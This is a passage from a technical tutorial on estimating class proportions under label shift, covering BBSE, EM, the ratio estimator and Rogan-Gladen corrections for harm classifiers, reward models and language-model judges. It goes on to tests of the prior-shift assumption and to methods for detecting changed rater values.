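More unlabelled messages help only up to a point. Even with an unlimited number, the better classifier's interval would still run from 36% to 44%, because 1,000 labelled messages leave its error rates uncertain. *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) proves more generally that, under prior shift alone, no estimator's squared error can shrink faster than one over the size of the smaller sample. If a company has millions of logged conversations but only a few hundred labels, the number of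 labels therefore limits how precise its estimate can be.

One response to noise is to pull the weights towards 1, the value they'd have if nothing had shifted. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, introduced this variant, known as RLLS. In the notation of *RLSbench* (2023), a benchmark for adapting models to new data, it chooses the weights that minimise

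‖Cw − μ‖ + λ‖w − 1‖.

The first term is large if the weights don't reproduce the target's output rates, and the second is large if the weights are far from 1. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. With two classes whose shares must add up to one, the formula gives one of only two answers. In the example, any λ below about 0.19 gives weights of 2 and 0.75, and any λ above it gives 1 and 1. With more classes, the answer can fall in between. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues retrained image classifiers with the resulting weights and found the largest gains in accuracy with small samples and large shifts.

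### The ratio estimator

A flag throws away most of what a score contains. The ratio estimator, which Vaz and colleagues analyse, replaces flags with any number g that a developer can calculate for each item:

θ = (average g in the target − average g among source negatives) / (average g among source positives − average g among source negatives).

If g is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, this is the Rogan-Gladen formula. If g is a predicted probability, it is a method proposed in 2010. g can also be a raw reward-model score. For example, if replies to factual questions average 1.5 and replies to moral disputes average −0.5, an overall average of 1.2 in the source means that 15% of prompts are disputes. If the average falls to 0.7 in the target, disputes have risen to (0.7 − 1.5)/(−0.5 − 1.5) = 40%. The arbitrary constants that pairwise training leaves in the scores don't bias the estimate, because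 the model adds the same constant to the same prompt in both populations.

The ratio estimator also requires slightly less than full prior shift. Items within a class may change as long as the distribution of g within the class doesn't. For example, the topic of moral disputes could change from euthanasia to parking spaces if the replies scored the same. But this condition is easy to break. If the company also switched to a language model whose replies all score 0.3 points higher, the target average would be 1.0, and the estimate would drop from 40% to 25%.

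Vaz and colleagues show that the ratio estimator, cut off at 0 and 1, attains the best possible rate under their conditions. They also derive its large-sample distribution, which gives confidence intervals for any choice of g. A good g separates the classes widely and varies little within each.

### Expectation-maximisation

The main alternative is older than BBSE. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, were concerned with classifiers trained on unrepresentative data, such as case-control studies, in which researchers deliberately recruit many sick people. They used expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure that alternates between estimating hidden labels and re-estimating the quantities that depend on them. Here it works as follows:

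1. Start with the source shares.
2. Use the current shares and the prior-shift formula to adjust each target item's class probabilities.
3. Average the adjusted probabilities over all target items. These averages are the new shares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the shares stop changing.

In the example, a flagged source message had a 0.16/0.24 = 67% chance of being harmful, and an unflagged one had a 0.04/0.76 = 5% chance. The target contains 38% flagged and 62% unflagged messages, so the first average probability of harm is 0.38 × 0.667 + 0.62 × 0.053 = 28.6%. Using this as the current harmful share raises the two probabilities to 76% and 8%, and their weighted average to 34.0%. The next rounds give 37.0% and 38.5%. Each round roughly halves the remaining distance to 40%, where the procedure converges.

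EM searches for the shares that make the target's outputs most probable, so the method is also known as maximum-likelihood label shift. The likelihood is concave in the weights, so it has no false peaks where the procedure could get stuck, and the starting point doesn't matter much as long as no class starts at zero.

EM and BBSE both give 0.40 here because both used only the flags. With graded scores, their estimates can differ, because BBSE treats a message rated 55% harmful and one rated 99% harmful the same if the classifier flags both, whereas EM uses the difference between the scores.

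*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this explains why EM usually does better. When EM used only the confusion matrix, as in the example, its errors were about the same as BBSE's. With finer probabilities, its mean squared error was two to ten times lower, depending on the size of the shift. The advantage therefore comes from the extra information, not from using likelihood instead of linear equations.

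### Why EM needs calibration

EM assumes the classifier's probabilities are accurate. Suppose the harm classifier is overconfident and gives every flagged message a 90% chance of being harmful, although the source raters judged only 67% of them harmful, while its probabilities for unflagged messages are correct. On the new population, EM then converges on 47% harmful instead of 40%. On the source population, it gives 29% instead of 20%, so it would indicate a shift where none exists. BBSE still gives 40% and 20%, because overconfidence doesn't change which messages are flagged.

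Garg and colleagues prove that, given enough data, EM finds the true weights if the classifier is calibrated on the source and its confusion matrix is invertible. Their error bound has one part that shrinks as the target sample grows and another, proportional to the calibration error, that more target data can't reduce.

With several classes, they require a strict form of calibration. Among all prompts that the classifier rates 50% factual, 30% creative and 20% moral dispute, those must be the actual shares. It isn't enough for the "20% moral dispute" ratings to be right on average across prompts whose other two ratings differ.

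Neural networks usually don't meet this standard without adjustment. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) showed that EM does worse than BBSE on an uncorrected network, but better than both BBSE and RLLS once its probabilities are suitably corrected. Ordinary temperature scaling divides all of a network's raw scores by one constant to make it less confident. The paper's bias-corrected version also adds a constant for each class, which fixes a tendency to over-predict particular classes. This correction needs labelled source data held out from training. BBSE and RLLS also need such data for the confusion matrix, so one held-out set can serve both purposes.

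They also suggested using the classifier's average output on held-out source data as the source share, instead of the true share. In the overconfident example, that average is 25.6%. EM would then correctly estimate no shift for the source population, but it would estimate the target weight for harmful messages as 1.67 instead of 2. In later experiments in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026), counting the source labels gave better results than averaging the classifier's outputs.

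EM can't estimate the proportions of situations from a pairwise reward model's output, because that output is the probability that one reply beats another, not the probability that a prompt is, say, a moral dispute. EM needs a separate, calibrated classifier of situations, while the ratio estimator can use the raw scores. If a language-model judge returns only a verdict, the remaining options are BBSE and EM on the confusion matrix, which are equivalent.

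### Language-model judges

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan-Gladen correction for judges that decide whether a reply is acceptable or which of two models replied better. People label a calibration set to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the judge labels everything else. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits.

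Several other corrections use exactly the same data. They give different answers when the calibration set comes from the source population and the judge's verdicts come from the target:

| Method | Calculation in the example | Estimate | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the flags | 0.38 | 38% | Flag rate equals harm rate |
| Reuse the source labels | 0.20 | 20% | Same share of harmful messages in both populations |
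| Prediction-powered inference | 0.38 + (0.20 − 0.24) | 34% | Same gap between harm rate and flag rate in both |
| Apply source probabilities to the flags | 0.38 × 0.667 + 0.62 × 0.053 | 29% | Same P(harmful given flag) in both |
| Rogan-Gladen | (0.38 − 0.10)/0.70 | 40% | Same P(flag given class) in both |

Under prior shift, only the Rogan-Gladen condition holds in general. Applying the source probabilities to the flags is the same as stopping EM after one round. Lee and colleagues simulated a shift by fixing the test set's accuracy at 50% and varying the calibration set's accuracy from 25% to 75%. Only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased throughout.

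When there is no shift, this robustness comes with much wider confidence intervals. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, drew both sets from the same Chatbot Arena data and labelled only 10% of it, or 40 to 50 comparisons per pair of models. Rogan-Gladen's 90% intervals were nearly useless, at 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. A tuned version of prediction-powered inference, which corrects the judge's average error instead of inverting its error rates, gave intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide with about the right coverage. The judges were weak, with sensitivity and specificity adding up to only 1.14 to 1.46. At 1.14, the Rogan-Gladen formula divides by 0.14, which magnifies any error about sevenfold. Chen and colleagues left changes in the class proportions to future work, and those changes are the reason to use Rogan-Gladen here.

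If you can get labels from the target population, counting them may be better. Lee and colleagues compare spending a fixed number of labels on calibrating a judge with spending them on measuring the harm rate directly. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, their formula implies that calibration can be better only if both are above about 85% and the true harm rate isn't too close to 0 or 1. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough. For the harm classifier in the example, calibration does almost as well as direct measurement.

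Lee and colleagues justify their assumption by noting that evaluators use the same judge and prompt on both datasets, but that isn't enough. Suppose a judge catches 95% of open insults and 50% of veiled ones. Its sensitivity is 80% if two thirds of harmful replies are open insults, but 65% if only one third are. The judge hasn't changed, but the mix of harmful replies has, so a correction based on 80% would be wrong.

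### How the estimators compare

Zhang and colleagues compared the main methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a neural network on 20,000 images, calibrated it on 1,000 to 4,000 others, and drew test sets with randomly altered class proportions. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated weights, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over 50 draws. "Calibrated" results use bias-corrected temperature scaling.

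| Method | Extreme shift, 1,000 calibration images | Extreme shift, 4,000 | Mild shift, 1,000 | Mild shift, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting predictions | 53.2 | 49.6 | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| RLLS, uncalibrated | 6.07 | 2.60 | 3.38 | 0.83 |
| EM, uncalibrated | 19.6 | 10.4 | 3.01 | 1.03 |
| EM, calibrated | 4.97 | 2.81 | 3.94 | 0.81 |
| Incremental update, calibrated | 3.83 | 2.39 | 2.12 | 0.41 |

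Under extreme shift, any correction is much better than none, and calibration cuts EM's error by about three quarters. Under mild shift with 1,000 calibration images, however, counting predictions is more accurate than any correction, because the corrections remove a small bias but add more noise. The same happened on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 500 calibration images. A developer with few labels and a small change in output rates may therefore do better to leave the rates uncorrected.

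The incremental update in the last row is Zhang and colleagues' own method. It counts the predicted classes of the items the classifier is most sure about and uses those shares as the first estimate. It then goes through the remaining items from most to least certain, adjusts each one's probabilities using the shares so far, and adds its most likely class to the count. A final pass repeats the adjustment for all items. Because only the most likely class counts, the probabilities can be somewhat miscalibrated without affecting the result.

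The method suits contested judgements less well than photographs, where a confident classifier is nearly always right. In the harm example, the most likely class is "harmful" for every flagged message and "acceptable" for every other message, so the method's estimate can be no better than the raw flag rate of 38%. EM reaches 40% by counting each flagged message as partly acceptable.

In *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification*, Chow (2022) derives SELSE, an estimator with the smallest possible large-sample variance within a family that includes both the adjusted count and EM. In experiments, its advantage was greatest when target items far outnumbered source items, as they usually do with logged conversations.

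The image benchmarks are kinder than real feedback. Researchers create the shift by resampling labelled images, so the prior-shift assumption is true by construction.

### Unfamiliar items and honest intervals

Real target data may contain items that belong to none of the known classes. Suppose 5% of the new messages are a kind of spam that the source never contained and that the classifier always flags. The flag rate among the other 95% is still 38%, but the overall rate rises to 41%, which raises the estimate from 40% to 44%. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2026) develops estimators that withstand contamination and shows that they include the maximum-likelihood estimator, which EM computes. It proves a limit on the error from contamination that depends on how much contamination there is, whatever the contaminating items look like.

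Sampling error also matters more when a developer uses the weights for something else, such as correcting scores. Li, Han and Ma (2026) show this in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* with prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels meant to contain the right label 90% of the time. When samples were small, sets built from a single best estimate of the weights contained the right label less than 90% of the time.

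They therefore calculate a range for each weight, without inverting the matrix. They put a confidence interval around every entry of C and μ, and keep all the non-negative weights that are consistent with some choice of values inside those intervals. Suppose each number in the harm example is accurate to within 0.02. The weights must then satisfy four conditions:

0.18 w(harmful) + 0.10 w(acceptable) ≥ 0.36

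0.14 w(harmful) + 0.06 w(acceptable) ≤ 0.40

0.06 w(harmful) + 0.74 w(acceptable) ≥ 0.60

0.02 w(harmful) + 0.70 w(acceptable) ≤ 0.64

Linear programming, which can find the largest and smallest values that such inequalities allow, gives a range of 1.52 to 2.60 for harmful messages and 0.60 to 0.87 for acceptable ones. The share of harmful messages could therefore be from 30% to 52%.

The ranges are valid even in small samples if the intervals for the entries are valid together. Li and colleagues prove that their ranges are never wider than those from an earlier method, which carries the intervals through the steps of solving the equations. With 200 or more classes, the earlier method's ranges were typically about 2,000 times as wide.

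Li and colleagues also tested a shift they hadn't created, from street images taken in Singapore to ones taken in Boston. Even with the true class weights, the prediction sets fell short of 90% coverage, probably because objects of the same class look different in the two cities. Sets based on the full ranges stayed above 90% because their extra width partly offset the effect of the violated assumption. That protection shrinks as the sample grows, because the ranges get narrower while the difference between the cities stays the same.

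## What unlabelled data can and cannot check

Every estimate in the previous section assumed prior shift. A flag rate of 38% means that 40% of messages are harmful only if the new population's harmful messages look like the old harmful ones and its acceptable messages look like the old acceptable ones. Unlabelled messages can sometimes disprove this assumption but can't prove it, and they contain no direct evidence about how the new population judges them.

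### Three accounts of one flag rate

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that knowing the source distribution P_source(x, y) and the target's input distribution P_target(x) exactly is not enough to determine how accurate an arbitrary classifier is on the target. The developer also needs assumptions that leave only one possible P_target(y|x).

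To see why, suppose two versions of P_target(y|x) both fit. Some messages are more likely to be harmful under the first version than under the second. Suppose one classifier flags all of these messages, another flags none of them, and the two agree on every other message. The two versions disagree about the difference in accuracy between the classifiers, so they must disagree about the accuracy of at least one of them.

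Garg and colleagues give an example in which the inputs of each class follow a bell curve, and only the shares of the two curves differ between source and target. The inputs are consistent with both prior shift and covariate shift, where each input keeps its old probability of belonging to each class. To predict the target error under prior shift, the developer multiplies each source error by the importance weight of its class. Under covariate shift, the multiplier is P_target(x)/P_source(x). The two calculations give different error rates, and the unlabelled inputs can't determine which is correct.

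The harm classifier has the same problem. Treat the flag as all that anyone knows about a message. Here are three accounts of the target population:

| | Prior shift | Covariate shift | Changed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Messages that raters call harmful | 40% | 28.6% | 20% |
| Harmful messages that are flagged | 80% | 89% | 80% |
| Acceptable messages that are flagged | 10% | 18% | 27.5% |
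| Flagged messages that are harmful | 84% | 67% | 42% |
| Classifier agrees with raters | 86% | 84% | 74% |

Under covariate shift, a flagged message is still harmful 67% of the time and an unflagged one 5% of the time, as in the source, but the new population contains more messages of the kind that gets flagged.

In the last column, 40% of messages resemble those that the source raters called harmful, just as under prior shift, but the new raters object to only half of them, so 20% of all messages count as harmful. The classifier flags 80% of the newly tolerated messages and 10% of those that both groups accept, so it flags (0.20 × 0.8 + 0.60 × 0.1)/0.80 = 27.5% of everything the new raters accept. A change in values alone can't raise the flag rate, so this explanation also requires a change in the messages.

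The choice of half was arbitrary. If the new raters object to a fraction r of the messages that resemble the old harmful ones, and to nothing else, the harmful share is 0.4r and the classifier's agreement with them is 0.62 + 0.24r. The flag rate is 38% for every r from 0 to 1, so agreement could be anywhere from 62% to 86%. More unlabelled messages wouldn't narrow that range, but a few dozen labels on flagged messages would be enough to separate the three columns.

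Some methods nevertheless predict accuracy from unlabelled data, often well. Garg and colleagues use labelled source data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of items below it equals the classifier's error rate. They then use the share of target items below the same threshold as the predicted error. Across image and text benchmarks, their predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But if the raters change their minds while the messages stay the same, the confidence scores and the predicted accuracy don't change.

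### When the equations can fail

When the classifier has as many output categories as there are classes, BBSE has as many equations as unknowns. If the confusion matrix is invertible, some set of weights always satisfies the equations, whatever kind of shift has occurred. The only possible warning is an impossible answer, such as a negative weight, which the harm classifier would produce only if its flag rate were below 10% or above 80%. In the changed-values account, the equations give an estimate of 40% harmful, twice the true figure, with no warning.

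Several methods remove even this warning automatically. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before retraining, because a negative weight would reward the model for getting that class wrong. When no non-negative weights satisfy the constraints, Li and colleagues report a range of 0 to 0 for the affected class. A developer should therefore save the raw estimate first.

An impossible estimate, below 0 or above 1, can also occur by chance when prior shift holds. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, tested the Rogan-Gladen correction on product reviews in experiments designed so that prior shift held. Of its 100 worst errors, 36 involved an estimate outside the range from 0 to 1. The very large errors came from training sets in which only 2% of reviews were positive, or only 2% negative, so one of the two error rates was estimated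 from very few examples.

More output categories make the assumption easier to refute. Suppose the harm classifier rates each message low, medium or high, and flags the last two:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful source messages | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Acceptable source messages | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Target under prior shift, 40% harmful | 62% | 16.8% | 21.2% |
| A different target | 62% | 25% | 13% |

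Both targets have a flag rate of 38%. In the last row, however, the low ratings imply that 40% of messages are harmful, the medium ratings imply 77%, and the high ratings imply 23%. No single share fits all three, so prior shift alone can't have produced this target from the source.

### The mixture test

A continuous score has, in effect, a very large number of categories. Under prior shift, the target's scores must be a mixture of the scores of harmful and acceptable source messages, in some proportion. Vaz and colleagues turn this into a test:

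1. Find the mixture of the two source distributions that comes closest to the target distribution. Call the remaining distance T. One possible distance is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves.
2. Estimate the target's harmful share, for example with the ratio estimator.
3. Smooth the two source distributions. Draw artificial source and target samples from them, of the same sizes as the real ones, using the estimated share for the target. Prior shift holds in these samples by construction.
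4. Calculate T for each artificial dataset. The p-value is the proportion of these that are at least as large as the real T.

For the last row of the table, the best mixture has 33% harmful messages and leaves a gap of 4.9 percentage points, far more than chance would produce with 1,000 source and 2,000 target messages.

If prior shift holds, a test at the 5% level should wrongly reject it about 5% of the time, and in simulations it did. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because the target scores can be a perfect mixture of the source classes' score distributions even when prior shift does not hold.

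In one of the simulations, acceptable source messages have scores centred on 0 and harmful ones have scores centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. In the target, 60% of messages are harmful and their scores are distributed as before, but the centre of the acceptable messages' scores has moved. If it has moved to 2, all target messages have the same score distribution as harmful source messages, so a "mixture" with 100% harmful messages fits perfectly. The test passes, and the ratio estimator returns 100% when the true share is 60%.

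A smaller violation is easier to catch. With a new centre of 1, the ratio estimator returns 80%. An 80:20 mixture of the source distributions would have a variance of 1.64, but the target's variance is only 1.24. The difference will show in a large enough sample, so the test can catch this 20-point error even though it can miss a 40-point one.

More generally, the test can't detect a violation if the target's acceptable messages score like a blend of old harmful and old acceptable ones, and its harmful messages score as before. This happens in the changed-values account, where the best mixture has 40% harmful messages and fits perfectly, although the new raters call only 20% of the messages harmful. A better score wouldn't help, because the messages are the same as they would be under prior shift and only the verdicts differ.

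Rejecting prior shift doesn't show that values have changed either. The extra medium ratings in the last row of the table could come from a community whose members insult one another affectionately, and the old raters would have accepted those messages too. In that case, prior shift is false and an estimate based on it is wrong, but both populations have the same standards.

The test also works with a pairwise reward model's raw scores if the classes are situations. In the previous section, switching to a language model whose replies all scored 0.3 points higher changed the estimated share of moral disputes from 40% to 25%. If the scores in each situation have a standard deviation of 1, the best-fitting mixture differs from the observed distribution by only about three percentage points. A developer would probably need several thousand scores to detect that difference, even though the estimated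 share is off by 15 percentage points.

One score can miss differences that other features would reveal. Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting each source item by the estimated weight of its class, then comparing the weighted averages of several features with the target's averages. Under prior shift, the two sets of averages should differ only by sampling error. The features must include something besides the outputs used to estimate the weights, because BBSE makes those match by construction. For messages, length and topic are natural choices. Lipton and colleagues think prior shift may still be a good enough approximation in small samples when an unrecorded variable, such as the rater's type, affects both the item and the label.

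### Testing for a shift or testing the assumption

Some tests with similar names, such as the one Lipton and colleagues offer for "detecting label shift", assume prior shift and check only whether the class proportions have changed. Under prior shift, with an invertible confusion matrix and no new classes, the class proportions are equal between the two populations if and only if the classifier's output rates are equal, so an ordinary two-sample test on the outputs is enough. As Vaz and colleagues point out, the earlier test by Saerens and colleagues also assumes prior shift, whereas the mixture test checks that assumption.

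With 1,000 source and 2,000 target messages, the difference between flag rates of 24% and 38% is about eight standard errors. A detection test would strongly reject "no shift" under all three accounts of the 38%. The tiny p-value is therefore not strong evidence for prior shift, which was a premise that the test did not check.

Without that premise, the test shows only that the two populations differ in some way. Lipton and colleagues mention that it can sometimes also detect covariate shift or concept shift. Equal output rates don't show that the populations are the same, since a change in values alone leaves the rates equal.

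*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) shows how completely the conclusion can depend on the premise. The researcher collects data in batches, each with some labelled and some unlabelled items. For each batch, the researcher fits a model to the labelled items, uses it to predict the labels of the rest, and compares these predictions with predictions from artificial datasets in which nothing has changed. An imaginary gambler bets against "nothing has changed", and the comparison determines how much the gambler wins or loses. If the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 times the starting stake, the test rejects "nothing has changed" at the 5% level, and the researcher can stop collecting data.

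The same winnings can mean that the class proportions have changed, if P(x|y) is fixed, or that people judge the same items differently, if P(x) is fixed. The procedure uses labels but doesn't test either condition. In the harm example, the flag rate shows that P(x) has changed, so the second interpretation doesn't apply. The first could still be wrong, because the raters' standards may have changed along with P(x).

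### What happens to the estimates when the assumption is false

González and colleagues measured the estimators' errors under other kinds of shift. They used Amazon reviews of books and electronics, with the star rating as the true label, and trained a simple classifier on 5,000 reviews to tell positive from negative. The estimators then estimated the share of positive reviews in samples of 500. The table gives the average error in percentage points. "Mixture fit" chooses the proportion at which the mixture of source scores is closest to the target scores, much like the first step of the mixture test.

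| | Count predictions | Average the probabilities | Rogan-Gladen | Mixture fit | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior shift of 30 points | 9.2 | 8.9 | 6.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Trained on electronics, used on books; 50% positive in both | 10.7 | 6.5 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 20.0 |
| Share of books 50 points higher; positive reviews up from 50% to 75% | 9.3 | 11.3 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Trained on electronics, used on books; positive reviews up from 50% to 75% | 23.1 | 21.3 | 22.5 | 18.8 | 23.6 |

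EM is the best method in the first row and the worst in the second, where its estimates were off by 20 points on average even though the share of positive reviews hadn't changed. EM treats every change in the scores as a change in proportions, so the difference between books and electronics produced a false shift in its estimates. Averaging the classifier's probabilities did much better, as one would expect if the probabilities stay correct from one product to the other.

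The third row is more encouraging for a developer who suspects both kinds of shift. There, the products and the proportions both changed, but the products changed less drastically, and EM was again the most accurate. In the last row, where the products changed completely, every method was off by about 19 points or more.

In another experiment, the researchers changed only the number of positive book reviews. This would be prior shift if "positive book review" were a separate class, but the estimators treated all positive reviews as one class. Their corrections became less accurate and sometimes did harm. The two uncorrected methods became more accurate, because the classifier was worse at recognising positive reviews of electronics and these errors happened to offset the methods' usual bias.

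In the experiment closest to a change in values, González and colleagues changed how many stars a review needed to count as positive. With equally many reviews at each rating from one to five stars, raising the threshold from three stars in training to four in the new population lowers the positive share from 60% to 40%. The reviews themselves don't change, so a working correction will keep estimating 60%, however many a developer collects. All six methods the researchers tested got worse as the two thresholds moved apart.

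González and colleagues also found a case that could mislead a comparison of methods. When the true share of positive reviews rose from 50% to 75% and the bar for a positive review stayed the same, averaging the classifier's probabilities gave an estimate about 15 points too low. Raising the bar in the target reduced this error because the classifier then overcounted borderline reviews. The two mistakes partly cancelled, even though the method hadn't adapted to the new standard, and in a slightly different population they could have added up. They conclude that there is no general way to reliably identify the type of shift in a real application.

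More data doesn't help when the assumption is wrong, and it can make the result look more trustworthy than it is. Li and colleagues show this in a simulation with five classes of points in a plane. In the target, the class proportions change and the variance of each class rises from 1 to 1.2. The table shows how often prediction sets contained the right label when they were meant to do so 90% of the time.

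| Sample size | 50 | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class weights | 87.2% | 87.3% | 87.2% | 87.3% | 87.2% |
| Best single estimate of the weights | 86.6% | 87.1% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Every plausible set of weights | 91.3% | 91.1% | 89.1% | 87.8% | 87.5% |
| Every plausible set of weights, when prior shift holds | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% | 90.7% | 90.5% |

Even the true weights give only 87%, so better knowledge of the new proportions can't fix the problem. In small samples the ranges are wide enough to hide it, as with the street images from Singapore and Boston, but with 5,000 items coverage is already below 90%. A mixture test is most likely to detect that the classes have spread out when the sample is large, so a developer with 100,000 items should run one before relying on a narrow range.

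## Testing with a small set of judgements from the new population

The most direct way to find out whether values have changed is to have members of both populations judge the same items. Suppose a developer takes 100 flagged messages from the target population and shows each one, with the conversation around it, to new raters and old raters. The new raters' verdicts can separate the three accounts of the 38% flag rate, and the old raters' verdicts reveal a fourth possibility:

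| Out of 100 flagged target messages | New raters call harmful | Old raters call harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Prior shift | 84 | 84 |
| Covariate shift | 67 | 67 |
| Changed values | 42 | 84 |
| Different messages, same values | 42 | 42 |

The predictions of 84, 67 and 42 have standard errors of 3.6, 4.7 and 4.9 messages. The two closest predictions are about four standard errors apart, and would still be more than two standard errors apart with only 40 messages. Unflagged messages are less useful here, because the new raters would call only 13, 5 or 6 out of 100 harmful.

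The last row describes the community whose members insult one another affectionately. A developer who asked only the new raters would see 42 instead of 84 and conclude that they were more tolerant, but the old raters accept the same messages. The developer can't learn this from the training data, because the old raters judged other messages there. Feedback datasets often have the same gap, as in PRISM, where people rate the replies in their own conversations.

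With pairwise data, both groups choose between the same two replies, and the developer compares how often each group prefers reply a.

### Analysing paired verdicts

Suppose one old rater and one new rater judge each of 100 messages:

| | New rater: harmful | New rater: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Old rater: harmful | 74 | 10 |
| Old rater: acceptable | 2 | 14 |

The old raters call 84 messages harmful and the new raters 76. Only the 12 disputed messages contribute to the difference, so its standard error is √(10 + 2 − 8²/100) = 3.4 messages. If the two groups had judged separate samples of 100, the standard error would be 5.6, and a difference of eight would be unremarkable. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no data, gives a probability of about 4% that a fair coin would split 12 disputes at least as unevenly as 10 to 2.

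Two raters can call the same number of messages harmful and still disagree about which ones. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives a general formula for the share of disputed items, which is the difference between the two raters' rates plus twice the smaller of the two disputed cells. Here that is 8% + 2 × 2% = 12%. If the disputes split 20 to 20, the rates would be equal, but the raters would disagree about 40% of the messages.

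The same paper warns that people can disagree only because they use a scale differently. If one person rates the harm of three replies as 4, 5 and 6, and another rates them 2, 5 and 8, their rankings and averages are the same, but with a threshold of 7 they disagree about the last reply.

Some disputes would also occur between two members of the same population. To measure how many, the developer needs at least two judges from each population for every item. If old raters call an item harmful with probability p and new raters with probability q, then

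(disagreement between the populations) − (average disagreement within them) = (p − q)².

In the earlier example, 62% of the source population and 41% of the target population prefer reply a. Two members of the source population disagree 47% of the time, two members of the target population disagree 48% of the time, and members of different populations disagree 52% of the time. Most of that 52% does not reflect a difference between the populations, since people disagree almost as often within each one. The excess over the average within-population rate is 0.044, which is the square of the 0.21 difference in preference rates. Averaged over many items, the excess also captures differences that go in opposite directions on different items and would cancel in a comparison of overall rates.

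Verdicts from the same rater tend to be similar, so 100 verdicts from ten people contain less information than 100 from a hundred people. The usual correction divides the number of verdicts by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number per rater and ρ is the correlation between one rater's verdicts. With n = 10 and ρ = 0.1, 100 verdicts are equivalent to about 53 independent ones, and the standard error for the 42 harmful messages rises from 4.9 to 6.8.

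Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that a test can overstate the evidence for a difference between models when it ignores who made each judgement. They resampled real ratings to simulate two AI models, one that matched human verdicts and one with 30% of its verdicts randomly altered. With 5,000 ratings simulated from a dataset in which 123 people had each judged all 350 conversations, the difference in accuracy had a p-value of 0.045. The p-value fell to 0.019 when the simulation didn't keep track of who had judged what.

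Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item than the usual three to five. On the same dataset, some measures that compare the whole spread of verdicts needed only 1,000 ratings, with 100 raters on each of ten conversations. But ten conversations can't cover many situations, so a test for changed values will usually need more items, even if that means fewer raters for each.

### Strictness and particular disputes

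New raters may be stricter or more lenient about everything, or they may differ only about certain kinds of messages. A regression can separate the two:

log-odds of "harmful" = item + group + (group × situation) + rater

The item term represents how harmful a message seems to people in general. The group term shifts the new raters' log-odds by the same amount for every message, so a value of −0.7 halves their odds of saying "harmful". The group × situation term lets the difference between groups vary across situations, such as gaming chats and family disputes. The rater term accounts for each person's strictness. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) included a rater term when relating people's attitudes to their toxicity ratings, because its raters had judged different numbers of posts.

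If only the group term is non-zero, both populations rank the messages in the same order but use different thresholds. If the group × situation term is non-zero, they can also rank the messages differently.

People can agree about the order and still draw the line in very different places. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) found this pattern when it compared nine language models with the human raters behind a collection of 50,070 social media comments. It used a Rasch model, a psychometric model much like this regression, with separate terms for the comment, the survey question, the rater and the answer category. The order of the comments on the language models' scale and the humans' scale correlated at 0.92, but the language models had a much higher threshold for saying that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide.

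#### Differential item functioning

Psychologists have long studied the same problem in tests and questionnaires. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people from different groups answer it differently even though they have the same level of the trait the test measures. DIF is uniform if one group is more likely to give a certain answer at every level of the trait, and non-uniform if the difference between groups depends on the level.

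To apply this to feedback, a developer can match raters by how many of the other messages they call harmful, then compare their verdicts on one disputed phrase. With invented numbers:

| Raters who call the phrase harmful | Old raters | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| Generally lenient | 20 of 50 | 15 of 100 |
| Generally strict | 80 of 100 | 26 of 50 |
| All | 100 of 150 | 41 of 150 |

Overall, the old raters' odds of calling the phrase harmful are 5.3 times the new raters', partly because the new panel contains more lenient people. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the comparisons within each row into one odds ratio, here 3.7. So old and new raters who are equally strict in general still disagree about this phrase. An odds ratio of 1 would have meant that general leniency explained the whole difference. The matching works only if most of the other messages are free of DIF, since otherwise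 "equally strict" means different things in the two groups.

Differential item functioning (DIF) is common in international questionnaires. In *Adjusting for cross-cultural differences in computer-adaptive tests of quality of life*, 30 of 40 questions showed DIF between at least two of Britain, Russia, Zimbabwe and India. *Assessing measurement equivalence of the Danish and Dutch Four-Dimensional Symptom Questionnaire* found one question on which Danes scored 0.39 points higher than equally distressed Dutch people. But in *Differential item functioning between English, German, and Spanish PROMIS® physical function ceiling*, only 4 of 35 questions about physical functioning showed DIF consistently, and the effect on total scores was negligible.

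### False signs of changed values

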